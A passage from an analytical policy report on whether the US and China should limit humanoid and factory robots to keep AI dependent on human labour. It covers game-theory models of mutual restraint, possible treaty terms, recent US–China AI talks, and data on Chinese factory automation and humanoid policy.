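These replies are persuasive if robots can do nearly all physical work. Binder concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but regards that as a claim about technology rather than economics. Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. The likelihood matters a great deal to a government because a small chance of falling far behind might justify keeping robot factories ready, while a large chance within ten years would make a long halt very hard to defend.

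Growth can be fast without complete automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates, production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 could take up the remaining one. This assumes that they can learn the work and move to where it is. Lee guesses that machines will do 95% to 99% of a typical job, which by the same arithmetic would allow production to grow 20- to 100-fold. A country could then have much of an industrial explosion while AI still depended on people. A law that reserved a few necessary steps for human workers might preserve that dependence while limiting growth far less than a ban on robots would, at least until output had grown 20-fold.

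Growth would be slower if costs were higher. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a doubling time of just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects. Oil would also run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years. A rival with a two-year head start would then be about twice as large instead of four times as large.

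Metals are a smaller problem. Copper is one of the scarcer metals, and Binder estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Computer chips may be a more serious limit. A reader of the technical account doubted that any amount of money could quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder answered that chips make up only a small part of the equipment needed, but he had not studied the question in detail.

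Other assumptions make the forecast too low. Binder uses factory methods from 2017, designed around human workers, and leaves out anything AI might invent.

Land and political permission are harder to put into an equation. Binder's equation leaves out land because no industry produces it. He expects regulation to slow the robots but not stop them, because some country would always allow them. His warning to the United States assumes that China would be such a country.

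### Should a worried country build faster?

Some people conclude that countries that care about safety should speed up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument about AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the greatest risks come from a tight race in which neither side has time to be careful, so every month of lead for the democracies also improves safety. The same reasoning applies to robots. A country two years ahead could halt for two years and still be level with its rival at the end, if the rival kept the same pace.

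The plan works only if the leader stops. Its companies would be making enormous profits by then, and its government might fear that the rival was closer than it seemed. The rival would also see the build-up and probably respond with one of its own. Meanwhile, the leader's robots would shorten the time until AI no longer depends on people. If robots in one country are enough to end that dependence everywhere, building them faster to gain a lead removes some of the safety the lead was meant to provide.

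In Binder's model of the transition, robots are a small part of the equipment that a fast-growing economy needs, and their number rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Power plants take longer to expand. A country could therefore limit robots now while building up its electricity supply and machine-tool industry, so that it would lose less time if it later had to lift the limit. A distrustful rival might still see the new plants as preparation for a race.

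## The case for slowing together, and what an agreement would need

A country that limits its robots only while its rivals do the same has less reason to fear falling behind, because it can start building again if they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence on the same condition. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even if China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide.

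Two governments might both want such an agreement and still break it, depending on how much they fear the robots compared with how much they expect to gain from them.

### When both sides would hold back

Robots might create an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would then prefer to hold back if the other did, and would build robots only because it feared the other would.

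To see which of these applies to robots, let mutual restraint score zero. A country that builds alone gains *g*, partly from growth and partly from pulling ahead. If both build, each gains a smaller amount, *b*, because neither pulls ahead. A country that holds back alone loses *s*. Suppose also that robots in either country are enough to end AI's dependence on human labour everywhere. The probability of a disaster then rises by *p* whether one country builds or both do. Each country would lose *L* in the disaster, so each has an expected loss of *pL*. Country A's score is listed first.

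| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −*s* − *pL*, *g* − *pL* |
| **A builds** | *g* − *pL*, −*s* − *pL* | *b* − *pL*, *b* − *pL* |

If B builds, A always does better by building too. If B holds back, A scores 0 by holding back too and *g* − *pL* by building. When *pL* is greater than *g*, A therefore prefers mutual restraint, and the game is an assurance game. When *pL* lies between *b* and *g*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be better off under restraint but each gains by cheating. When *pL* is smaller than *b*, neither country wants a limit.

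If building alone is worth two years of national income, building together is worth one, holding back alone costs two, and the disaster costs 40, then the threshold is an added risk of 2/40, or 5%.

| Added risk of disaster | A's score if it builds alone | Each side's score if both build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 0.2 | Neither wants a limit |
| 4% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
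| 10% | −2 | −3 | Assurance game |

For the last row to apply, leaders in both countries would have to believe that robots add ten percentage points to the risk. The MIRI draft reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, but that figure covers every way AI might cause it. If four-fifths of that risk would remain without robots, robots would add only two points, and in this example neither country would want to limit them.

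The leaders would also have to believe that a limit works. If mutual restraint removed only half of the added risk, the threshold would double to 10%. It would fall to 1% for someone who thinks extinction is as bad as losing 200 years' income, rather than 40.

Fast growth raises the added risk at which a government would prefer mutual restraint. Binder expects that once robots can build robots, a short lead could make a country several times as large as its rival. Building alone might then be worth ten years' income. If the disaster still cost 40 years' income, the government would prefer mutual restraint only if the added risk were above 25%.

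Trust matters even in the assurance game. At an added risk of 10%, A gains 2 by holding back if B does, but loses 3 if B builds. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is at least 60% likely to do the same. At an added risk of 20%, a one-in-three chance is enough. Inspections would help by giving each side better grounds to expect the other to hold back.

Conditional restraint can work in the prisoner's dilemma too. At an added risk of 4%, A gains 0.4 by building alone, but if B soon notices and builds as well, both end up at −0.6. A benefits from cheating only if it can hide the cheating long enough to gain a useful lead. Today, hiding it for a few months would make little difference. In an economy that doubled every year, hiding it for six months would leave A about 1.4 times as large as a rival that started at the same size.

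### The parts of an agreement

An agreement on robots would need at least the following parts. The terms are hypothetical and describe a treaty that would begin with China and the United States and limit humanoids and similar machines.

| Part | A possible term | A likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Thing limited | A yearly quota of mobile robots with dexterous hands | Firms sell bodies and hands separately |
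| Parties | China and the United States, then other makers of robots, chips and key parts | Production moves to countries outside the treaty |
| Trigger for entry | Both have ratified, and a million such robots are at work worldwide | Each side rushes to build before the limit starts |
| Civilian exemptions | Safety research, rescue and nuclear clean-up | Firms relabel ordinary robots |
| Military exemptions | Bomb disposal and battlefield machines, but no robots in arms factories | Armies refuse inspection |
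| Penalties | Loss of trade in robot parts, and the other side's limits lapse | Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Exit | One year's notice | A country prepares to build before it gives notice |

The two sides would probably argue first over the quota. If every country froze its output of humanoids at the 2025 level, China could keep making about nine times as many as the rest of the world combined. An equal quota for each country would remove that lead, so China would want something in return.

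A treaty that covered both AI and robots might be easier to balance than two separate treaties, because it would ask each country to give up the lead it has. MIRI's researchers admit that their plan would give up America's lead in AI, and a combined treaty would ask China to give up its lead in robotics in return.

Deciding what should trigger the limits is also difficult. Countries would give up little by setting them early, because today's humanoids are not worth much, but few leaders will fear machines that work half as fast as people. Later the danger may be easier to see, but each government will have more to lose from limits.

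Military exemptions could undo the agreement. Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. If the treaty let arms factories use unlimited robots, each side would still have the capacity its rival feared most, and the robots could later move to other work. If it banned all military robots, armies would lose machines that keep soldiers away from bombs. A narrower exemption could cover only battlefield machines that are useless in a factory or data center, such as attack drones.

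The penalty needed depends on which game the countries are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A gains 0.4 years' income by cheating, so any penalty larger than that would be enough to deter it. In the assurance game, a country that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat, so money spent on inspections may achieve more than harsher sanctions.

The notice period for leaving the agreement should be at least as long as the other side needs to restart production. Otherwise the country that leaves gets a head start.

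### What the published proposals limit

The best-known treaty proposals limit computing power. Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that several existing models exceeded. Runs above 10²² would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide.

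The researchers' summary of the draft's main provisions includes no limit on robots or factories, so a company could build as many robot bodies as it liked. But a data centre that steered a large fleet of robots would probably need monitoring, and the training ban could cover the biggest robot models.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft that borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It too targets computing power, as do the caps Aguirre proposes. Aguirre thinks governments could begin with national rules, but that containing AI in the longer term would take international agreements, as controlling nuclear weapons does now.

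Chips are an attractive target for an AI treaty because they are expensive and specialised, and a leading AI model needs thousands of them. Robots are harder to single out because, as Binder points out, a humanoid uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, including motors, batteries and sensors. A treaty on robots would therefore need its own definitions and inspections.

MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and describe how governments could build up to it in stages. A robot treaty could also start small. The two countries might first exchange figures on how many humanoids they make, which would require little of either and give each a baseline for judging later promises.

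### Where US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials now talk regularly about AI, but they have not agreed to slow it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments decided to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought such talks would also show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

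The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

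In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that the US and China also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

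The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on both countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would rule out strict national laws as well. On either account, a treaty seems unlikely while he is president.

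Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed on one principle: humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the United States had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

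This principle is more relevant to robotics than anything else the two governments have announced, but it would not limit how many robots either country builds. One officer could order 100,000 armed robots into battle without violating the principle. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would another country build the robots anyway?

Other countries would be strongly tempted to ignore a joint American and Chinese ban. Binder argues that an automated economy could develop almost anywhere, and that a country allowing the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. Many countries have enough raw materials, and a state with few people could become a great military power. He concludes that at least one country would allow the robots.

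China and the United States would therefore need other countries to join. Japan and Germany make robots and precision parts. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need. If these countries stayed out, they could supply anyone who wanted to build robots. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, so robot companies might move there. Russia would matter because it has a large arms industry and long experience with sanctions.

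MIRI's researchers think China and the United States together could bring nearly every other country into an agreement. The two would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threaten sanctions against countries that refused. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a holdout's attempt to build superintelligence. Disruption is more plausible against a small country than against Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

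The coalition would also have time to act. Even if a holdout's economy doubled every year while the coalition's stood still, a holdout that started at one-fiftieth of the coalition's size would need between five and six years to catch up. It would probably need longer, because growth would start slowly. If the first two doublings took as long as in Binder's model of the transition, catching up would take about ten years. A country that had to import its first robots, chips and machine tools might take longer still.

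But a holdout could become dangerous long before it caught up. AI might need only a modest number of robots to keep itself running, and a small country could build those within a few years. The coalition would have to intervene while the holdout still looked weak, when coalition members might see little reason to pay for sanctions or risk a war.

The best reply to Binder is that his forecast requires both capable robots and AI able to run them, so the coalition needs to deny the holdout only one of them. AI looks easier to block, since it depends on chips that few companies can make. A country with a million robot bodies but no advanced AI could not start the kind of growth he describes. A robot treaty would therefore be much stronger if paired with limits on chips. But a government able to enforce the chip limits would need the robot treaty less, except as a backup in case those limits failed.

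## How automated Chinese factories are

China has far more factory robots than any other country, but it has so many factory workers that it has fewer robots per worker than the United States. Its most famous "unmanned" factory still employs people, perhaps more than two thousand. A country that slowed its own robotics today would be falling behind China, which is automating very fast but is still a long way from factories that can run and build more factories without workers.

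### New robots and where they go

The world's factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). China installed 354,000 of them, about nine times as many as the United States, which overtook Japan as the second-largest market. The table gives the IFR's installation figures. Its last column comes from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade-news article on the IFR's latest count of robots per worker.

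| | New robots in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

China had 2,027,000 industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Factories installed another 354,000 in 2025 but will have scrapped some older machines, so the total at the end of that year was at most 2.38 million, nearly half of the world's five million. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

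Three industries took 72% of China's new robots in 2025. Electronics makers installed 96,400, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations in other industries are small and erratic. Food and drink firms installed 86% more robots in 2024 than the year before, then 37% fewer in 2025. Makers of textiles, leather and clothing installed 5,700 in 2024. Popa reports a 92% fall for textiles, which would leave fewer than 500 in an industry with millions of workers.

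Before the 2025 figures came out, Grant-Chapman and colleagues identified food and textiles as the industries where robots were spreading fastest. They also warned that Chinese firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies. Some of the 2024 boom may reflect such exaggeration.

Chinese makers supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. A decade ago, imports met nearly three-quarters of Chinese demand. The Chinese makers' share was 57% in 2024 and fell because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27% and their own by only 15%. The share also varies by industry. In 2024, it was 90% of the new robots in metal and machinery plants but only 31% of those in car plants, where Japanese and European makers have been selling for decades.

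### Robots per worker

To compare countries of different sizes, the IFR uses robot density:

density = 10,000 × robots at work ÷ people employed in manufacturing

Until recently, this measure put China near the top. In November 2024 the IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan to rank third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers, despite a "huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". People were still quoting the figure of 470 the following summer, including Liu (2025) in *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*.

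The IFR later switched to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and China dropped to 22nd place, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024. The number of robots had not fallen, but the new data counted far more workers. With 2,027,000 robots, a density of 166 implies about 122 million factory workers, more than three times the earlier number. The older count probably missed most of the people who work for small and private firms.

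Both figures for China are still used. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give the new count of 166, which puts China behind the United States, but elsewhere they use 470 to argue that the United States, with 295, has an automation gap to close.

By 2025 China had climbed to 19th place, with 193 robots per 10,000 workers. That is one robot for every 52 workers, compared with one for every 31 in the United States and one for every nine in South Korea. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robotics association A3, told The Robot Report that China would probably move up quickly at its present pace. Between 2024 and 2025, China's robot density rose by 16% and America's by 5%. At those rates, China would overtake the United States in about five years. If each country instead kept adding the same number of robots per 10,000 workers each year (27 in China, 16 in America), it would take about twelve.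 With today's workforce, China would need 13 million robots to match South Korea, well over twice as many as the world has.

Robot density is a rough measure of automation. One arm might do the work of three people across three shifts, or only half of one person's work. The measure excludes machines built for a single job, which do much of the work in a phone factory. Density also rises when workers leave, even if nobody buys a robot. The worker counts may also still be under revision. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when its factories installed 30,000 robots, which is hard to explain by scrapped machines alone.

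The total of two million robots is the relevant figure for a rival that fears China's output, since the robots weld and assemble just as much however many people work beside them. For someone who wants AI to keep needing human labour, the 122 million workers matter more, and their number is reassuring.

### Xiaomi's phone factory

Individual plants can be far more automated than the national average. The most famous example is the phone factory that the electronics company Xiaomi opened in 2024 in Changping, a district of Beijing. In 2020 the company had planned something more radical, a "completely-unmanned" plant, according to *Xiaomi plans new intelligent factory to make 10m smartphones annually* (Cheng, 2020).

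*Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (Shi, 2024) reports the figures that Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, gave when mass production began: 81,000 square metres, 11 phone lines, a cost of 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) and a capacity of ten million phones a year. Lei said in a video that "100% of the key processes are automated", so people may still work on processes he did not consider key. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* quotes him but also says that no humans work on the lines and that the whole factory is 100% automated, although it mentions people in gowns and caps in the control room.

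News sites have also exaggerated the plant's speed. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* is one of many articles that make the same claim. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so ten million phones a year is one every 3.15 seconds, as SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* points out. The table converts each published rate into a yearly total, assuming the plant never stops.

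| Published rate | Seconds per phone | Phones a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million a year (Lei) | 3.15 | 10 million |
| Up to 30,000 a day (Xinhua, in Shi) | 2.9 | 11 million |
| One a second (BGR) | 1 | 31.5 million |
| 600 an hour on each of 11 lines (from Schmidt's visit, below) | 0.55 | 58 million |

The one-second figure may come from a different factory. In November 2019 Lei said that a plant Xiaomi was building in Yizhuang, another part of Beijing, would make 60 phones a minute, according to Gizmochina's *Xiaomi 5G factory can make 60 smartphones per minute* (2019). But that plant was to make a million phones in its first year, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi to launch first manufacturing plant in December in Beijing* (2019). A million a year is one every 32 seconds, so 60 a minute was at best a peak speed.

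Another popular figure, that the Changping plant assembles a phone in six seconds, probably refers to the time between one finished phone and the next. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, attributes the figure to Xiaomi. Each phone there goes through more than 200 steps, including a test that simulates everyday use, so it must take far longer than six seconds to make. Schmidt reports in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* that the company said one of its lines makes 600 phones an hour, or one every six seconds.

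Eleven lines running nonstop at that speed would make nearly six times the plant's stated capacity, so either most of the lines are slower than the one Xiaomi described to Schmidt, or they are idle much of the time. The plant might be able to make more than a phone a second for short periods, but over a year it averages one every three seconds.

Each of Xiaomi's lines still needs 220 employees, compared with 450 for a conventional line that runs half as fast. If all 11 lines have that many, they employ about 2,400 people. Schmidt describes workers cleaning camera lenses under a microscope. Huy Duc reports that others load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. Technicians step in when the software raises an alarm. Xiaomi puts its degree of automation at 81%, and if that is a share of steps, people still do about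 40 of the 200. These numbers all come from the company, which invited Schmidt and forbade him to take photographs.

Xiaomi's line still uses about three-quarters less labour per phone than the conventional line, with 0.37 employees for each phone it makes per hour instead of 1.5. Cotra worries about this pattern, in which the number of people a process needs falls a long way before it reaches zero. However, the Changping plant only assembles phones. Other plants, with their own workers, make the chips, screens and batteries.

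### Chang'an's car plant

When Chang'an opened its car plant in Chongqing, it claimed the plant was Asia's largest dark factory. At one car a minute, the plant would make 1,440 cars a day, or about 525,000 a year if it never stopped. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that automation lets it build cars for 20% less than traditional methods. The plant could in theory run without people, but we can infer little from that about how many actually work there.

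KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla armed with 1000 EV factory robots* describes a similar plant, where Xiaomi makes electric cars. Robots assemble the car bodies without human help, and a finished car comes off the line every 76 seconds. The plant still has 1,000 people on each shift, or 21 hours of labour per car. At that rate, a plant that finished a car every minute would need nearly 1,300 people on each shift. Chang'an may well manage with fewer, but it would have to be far more efficient than Xiaomi to manage with none. Grant-Chapman and colleagues accept that even highly automated Chinese factories still need some human labour, and expect it to be several years before Chinese companies run plants abroad with almost none.

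### Older claims about factories without people

Lights-out production dates back to 2001, when the Japanese robot maker Fanuc opened its first fully automated line, according to New Atlas. New Atlas also cites a CNN Money report that by 2003, robots at a Fanuc factory near Mount Fuji were building about 50 robots a day and running unsupervised for up to a month at a time.

The robots near Mount Fuji carried out only one stage of the process that Binder and Davidson and Hadshar expect to transform the economy, in which robots make more robots. They did not mine the metal, make the electronics or build the next factory, and someone had to come back within the month. At 50 a day, the factory could make about 18,000 robots a year, but it could not double that output by itself. It was also unusually easy to automate, because Fanuc designed both the product and the machines that made it. Most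 manufacturers did not follow, and more than twenty years later the world's factories have one robot for every 66 workers.

News outlets have also exaggerated a claim about Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. In May 2016 the South China Morning Post quoted a government publicity official in Kunshan, a city near Shanghai, who said that robots had allowed a Foxconn factory there to cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000. Other outlets then reported that Foxconn had replaced 60,000 workers with robots. But 60,000 was the total fall in headcount at one factory, and weaker orders or ordinary staff turnover could have caused part of it. Foxconn told the BBC that it was automating repetitive tasks but denied that this meant long-term job losses.

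### China's smart-factory grades

Official Chinese grades for advanced factories measure something other than the absence of workers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set out four of them in *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), a notice on developing smart factories:

| Grade | What the plant should work on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Digital equipment and network connections | The company assesses itself |
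| Advanced | Digital transformation and coordination over networks, to a standard that leads its industry in the region | Provincial authorities or centrally owned state groups |
| Excellent | The same, plus "intelligent" upgrading, to a standard that leads the country | A national selection |
| Leading | The top grade, above all of these | A national selection |

A factory could connect every machine to a network, track every part and still employ thousands of production workers, so the number of plants with a high grade is poor evidence of how many run without workers.

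There appears to be no official count of unstaffed factories. Companies mostly apply the label "dark factory" to their own plants, and counting them would first require a definition. It would have to settle whether to include a plant with nobody on the production floor but 50 technicians in a control room, or one that runs in the dark at night but has a full day shift. A government that wanted to limit unstaffed factories would need to settle the same cases.

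### The work that still needs people

Parts of some plants already run by themselves. All About Industries, citing an executive's social media post, reports that the plastic-moulding and sheet-metal workshops at a Xiaomi appliance factory in Wuhan operate without human intervention under normal conditions. These jobs suit machines because the incoming material is uniform and each press repeats one movement thousands of times.

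The phrase "under normal conditions" excludes maintenance, though, which is difficult to automate because faults vary. Changping's software can raise a glue pump's pressure when the weather thickens the glue, and it can warn of some breakdowns. But a person still has to open the machine, find the worn part among the cables and replace it.

Changeovers are another obstacle. When a factory switches to a new model, technicians may have to fit new grippers, move the holders that keep parts in place and reset the tests. Xiaomi says it has cut its changeover time from a week to ten hours. For a line that switched models once a month, that would reduce the time lost from 23% to just over 1%. Firms that make many products in small batches switch far more often and have fewer sales to cover the cost of each reprogramming, so it may be cheaper to keep people.

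Flexible parts pose a different problem for robots. A steel door panel keeps its shape, so a robot can pick it up from the same place every time, but a cable, rubber seal or piece of cloth bends when a gripper touches it, and the robot has to keep tracking where it is. People do this largely by feel. This difficulty helps explain why robots can weld a car body without people while people still fit much of the wiring and trim, and why clothing makers buy so few robots.

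Better AI could help with all three. The IFR expects factories to adopt AI widely in ordinary industrial robots over the next five to ten years, but does not expect humanoids to become all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term. It has some stake in that forecast, because it represents the makers of the industrial robots that humanoids would compete with.

Makers of general-purpose robots hope their robots will take over the jobs that people still do at plants like Changping. Since machines already do most of the repetitive work there, a robot that could clean a lens, clear a jam and fit a cable might quickly replace the workers left on the lines. The average Chinese factory has one robot for every 52 workers, so the same robot would still have to learn most of the work there.

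## China's humanoid robot policy since 2023

The Chinese government hopes humanoid robots will do jobs that fixed robot arms cannot. Chinese companies now make most of the world's humanoids, and their output is multiplying each year. But buyers have found little productive work for the robots so far, and in 2026 the government began ordering provinces and state-owned companies to find work for them.

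### The 2023 guidelines

On 2 November 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published its *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (人形机器人创新发展指导意见), dated 20 October. The ministry predicted that humanoids could be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric cars. It set goals for 2025 and 2027 but did not specify how many robots companies should make.

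By 2025 it wanted a basic innovation system, breakthroughs in the main technologies and a secure supply of core parts. It also wanted companies to mass-produce humanoids of an advanced international standard, though the Chinese term, 批量生产, can also mean producing in batches, which is easier. It wanted two or three of those companies to have global influence. By 2027 it wanted a secure and reliable supply chain, a world-class industry, and humanoids at work throughout the economy.

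The ministry divided the technology into a "brain", a "cerebellum" and a body with limbs. The brain is a large AI model that interprets the robot's surroundings and selects its actions. It runs partly on the robot and partly in the cloud. The cerebellum is the software that controls movement. For the body, the ministry asked for dexterous hands, light skeletons, electronic skin, dedicated chips and longer battery life. A robot with part of its brain in the cloud receives instructions from a data centre over the kind of link that Vermeer and colleagues want to restrict.

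The ministry wanted humanoids to do three kinds of work. In dangerous places, they would guard important sites, handle civilian explosives and carry out rescues. In factories, starting with electronics and cars, they would assemble, carry and inspect goods and maintain equipment. They would also help in hospitals, homes, farms and warehouses. Of these jobs, maintenance is the one that people still mostly do even in highly automated plants.

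The ministry devoted one paragraph to safety. It asked for robots that do not harm people or the environment, better protection against hacking, risk assessments of the machines and their software, and research into ethical standards. It did not mention AI escaping human control or workers losing their jobs, and it set no limits on the robots' capabilities.

All this was ambitious for 2023. MERICS's *Humanoid robots + China's charm offensive towards foreign firms + 5G* described an early-stage industry with unreliable, expensive machines. CGTN (2023) reported that China lagged in basic parts and operating systems.

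### Money, training centres and the Five-Year Plan

Local governments and companies moved quickly. Within days of the guidelines, companies that make robots, parts and AI models had set up a humanoid innovation centre in Beijing to develop hardware and software that other firms could build on, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023). Shanghai and Shenzhen also have centres. In 2025 a training centre opened in Beijing with full-size copies of 16 settings, from production lines to homes, where humanoids practise tasks such as wiping tables and sorting rubbish. The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) calls it the largest in China. Training centres like this exist because robots need recordings of physical work to learn from, and no existing collection compares to the huge stock of text used to train chatbots.

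The most quoted funding figure is 1 trillion yuan (€120 billion), which MERICS attributes to a national venture capital fund and three regional ones. But that money is spread over 20 years and also covers other new technologies. Some provinces and cities also pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or give discounts on humanoids.

Cities have set their own targets. Shanghai wants to become a "globally influential hub" for embodied AI (Shanghai Municipality, 2025). Dongguan, a manufacturing city in the south, wants more than 1,000 intelligent-robot companies and industry revenue above 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to its action plan, *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025-2027 年）* (2025). By January 2026 China had more than 140 humanoid makers, a vice minister said in Gasgoo's *MIIT Clarifies Next Key Priorities for Humanoid Robots*. They shipped about 14,400 robots in 2025, an average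 of about 100 each. Officials have begun to warn of overinvestment.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, lists embodied AI among the top new industries. Thousands of regional and industry plans must now follow it, as the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) explains. The federation takes the plan to mean that humanoids will become a commercial product towards 2030, which is less optimistic than the 2023 goal of having them throughout the economy by 2027.

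MERICS describes related policies that aim to build pilot production lines for humanoids and to double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030. That number rose 16% in 2025 and would double in under five years at the same rate, so the second aim requires little more than keeping up the present pace.

### The June 2026 programme

Robots need experience in real workplaces to improve, but few customers want to be the first to try them. In June 2026 MIIT and the agency that supervises state-owned companies decided that the state would try them first. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) reports that each of ten chosen provinces must find at least 20 uses for humanoids and other embodied AI, and each centrally owned company at least ten. The two agencies want to select more than 100 valuable applications from these. Tian's *From dance to factory floor*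 (2026) reports that the provinces and companies had until the end of June to submit plans and until the end of November to report progress.

China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026) says that regulators are encouraging companies to lease the robots or pay according to the work done, instead of buying them. The makers would then bear more of the risk that a robot turns out to be slow.

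Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) puts the target at more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* describes a weaker target, the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000. The official planning form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, also has boxes for wheeled humanoids, four-legged robots and other products. The government might therefore declare success with far fewer than 10,000 humanoids at work.

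The form's sample entry shows what officials would count as good enough. Before a battery pack leaves the factory, a worker plugs in a test connector carrying several hundred volts, then unplugs it. The job is dangerous, and it is hard for ordinary machines because the packs vary. The robot should finish each cycle within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. A robot that barely met both requirements would fail about once every 25 minutes, so the factory would probably still want a person nearby.

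The sample calls for ten robots. If that were typical, 10,000 robots would need 1,000 workplaces. By October officials were testing or using embodied AI in more than 300 priority settings, but each setting might have anywhere from one robot to a hundred.

### How many humanoids China makes

In October 2026, Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, said that China's production of humanoid robots had passed 40,000 by the end of June and would exceed 100,000 for the year, according to the China.org.cn report *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, that the world made about 16,000 in 2025.

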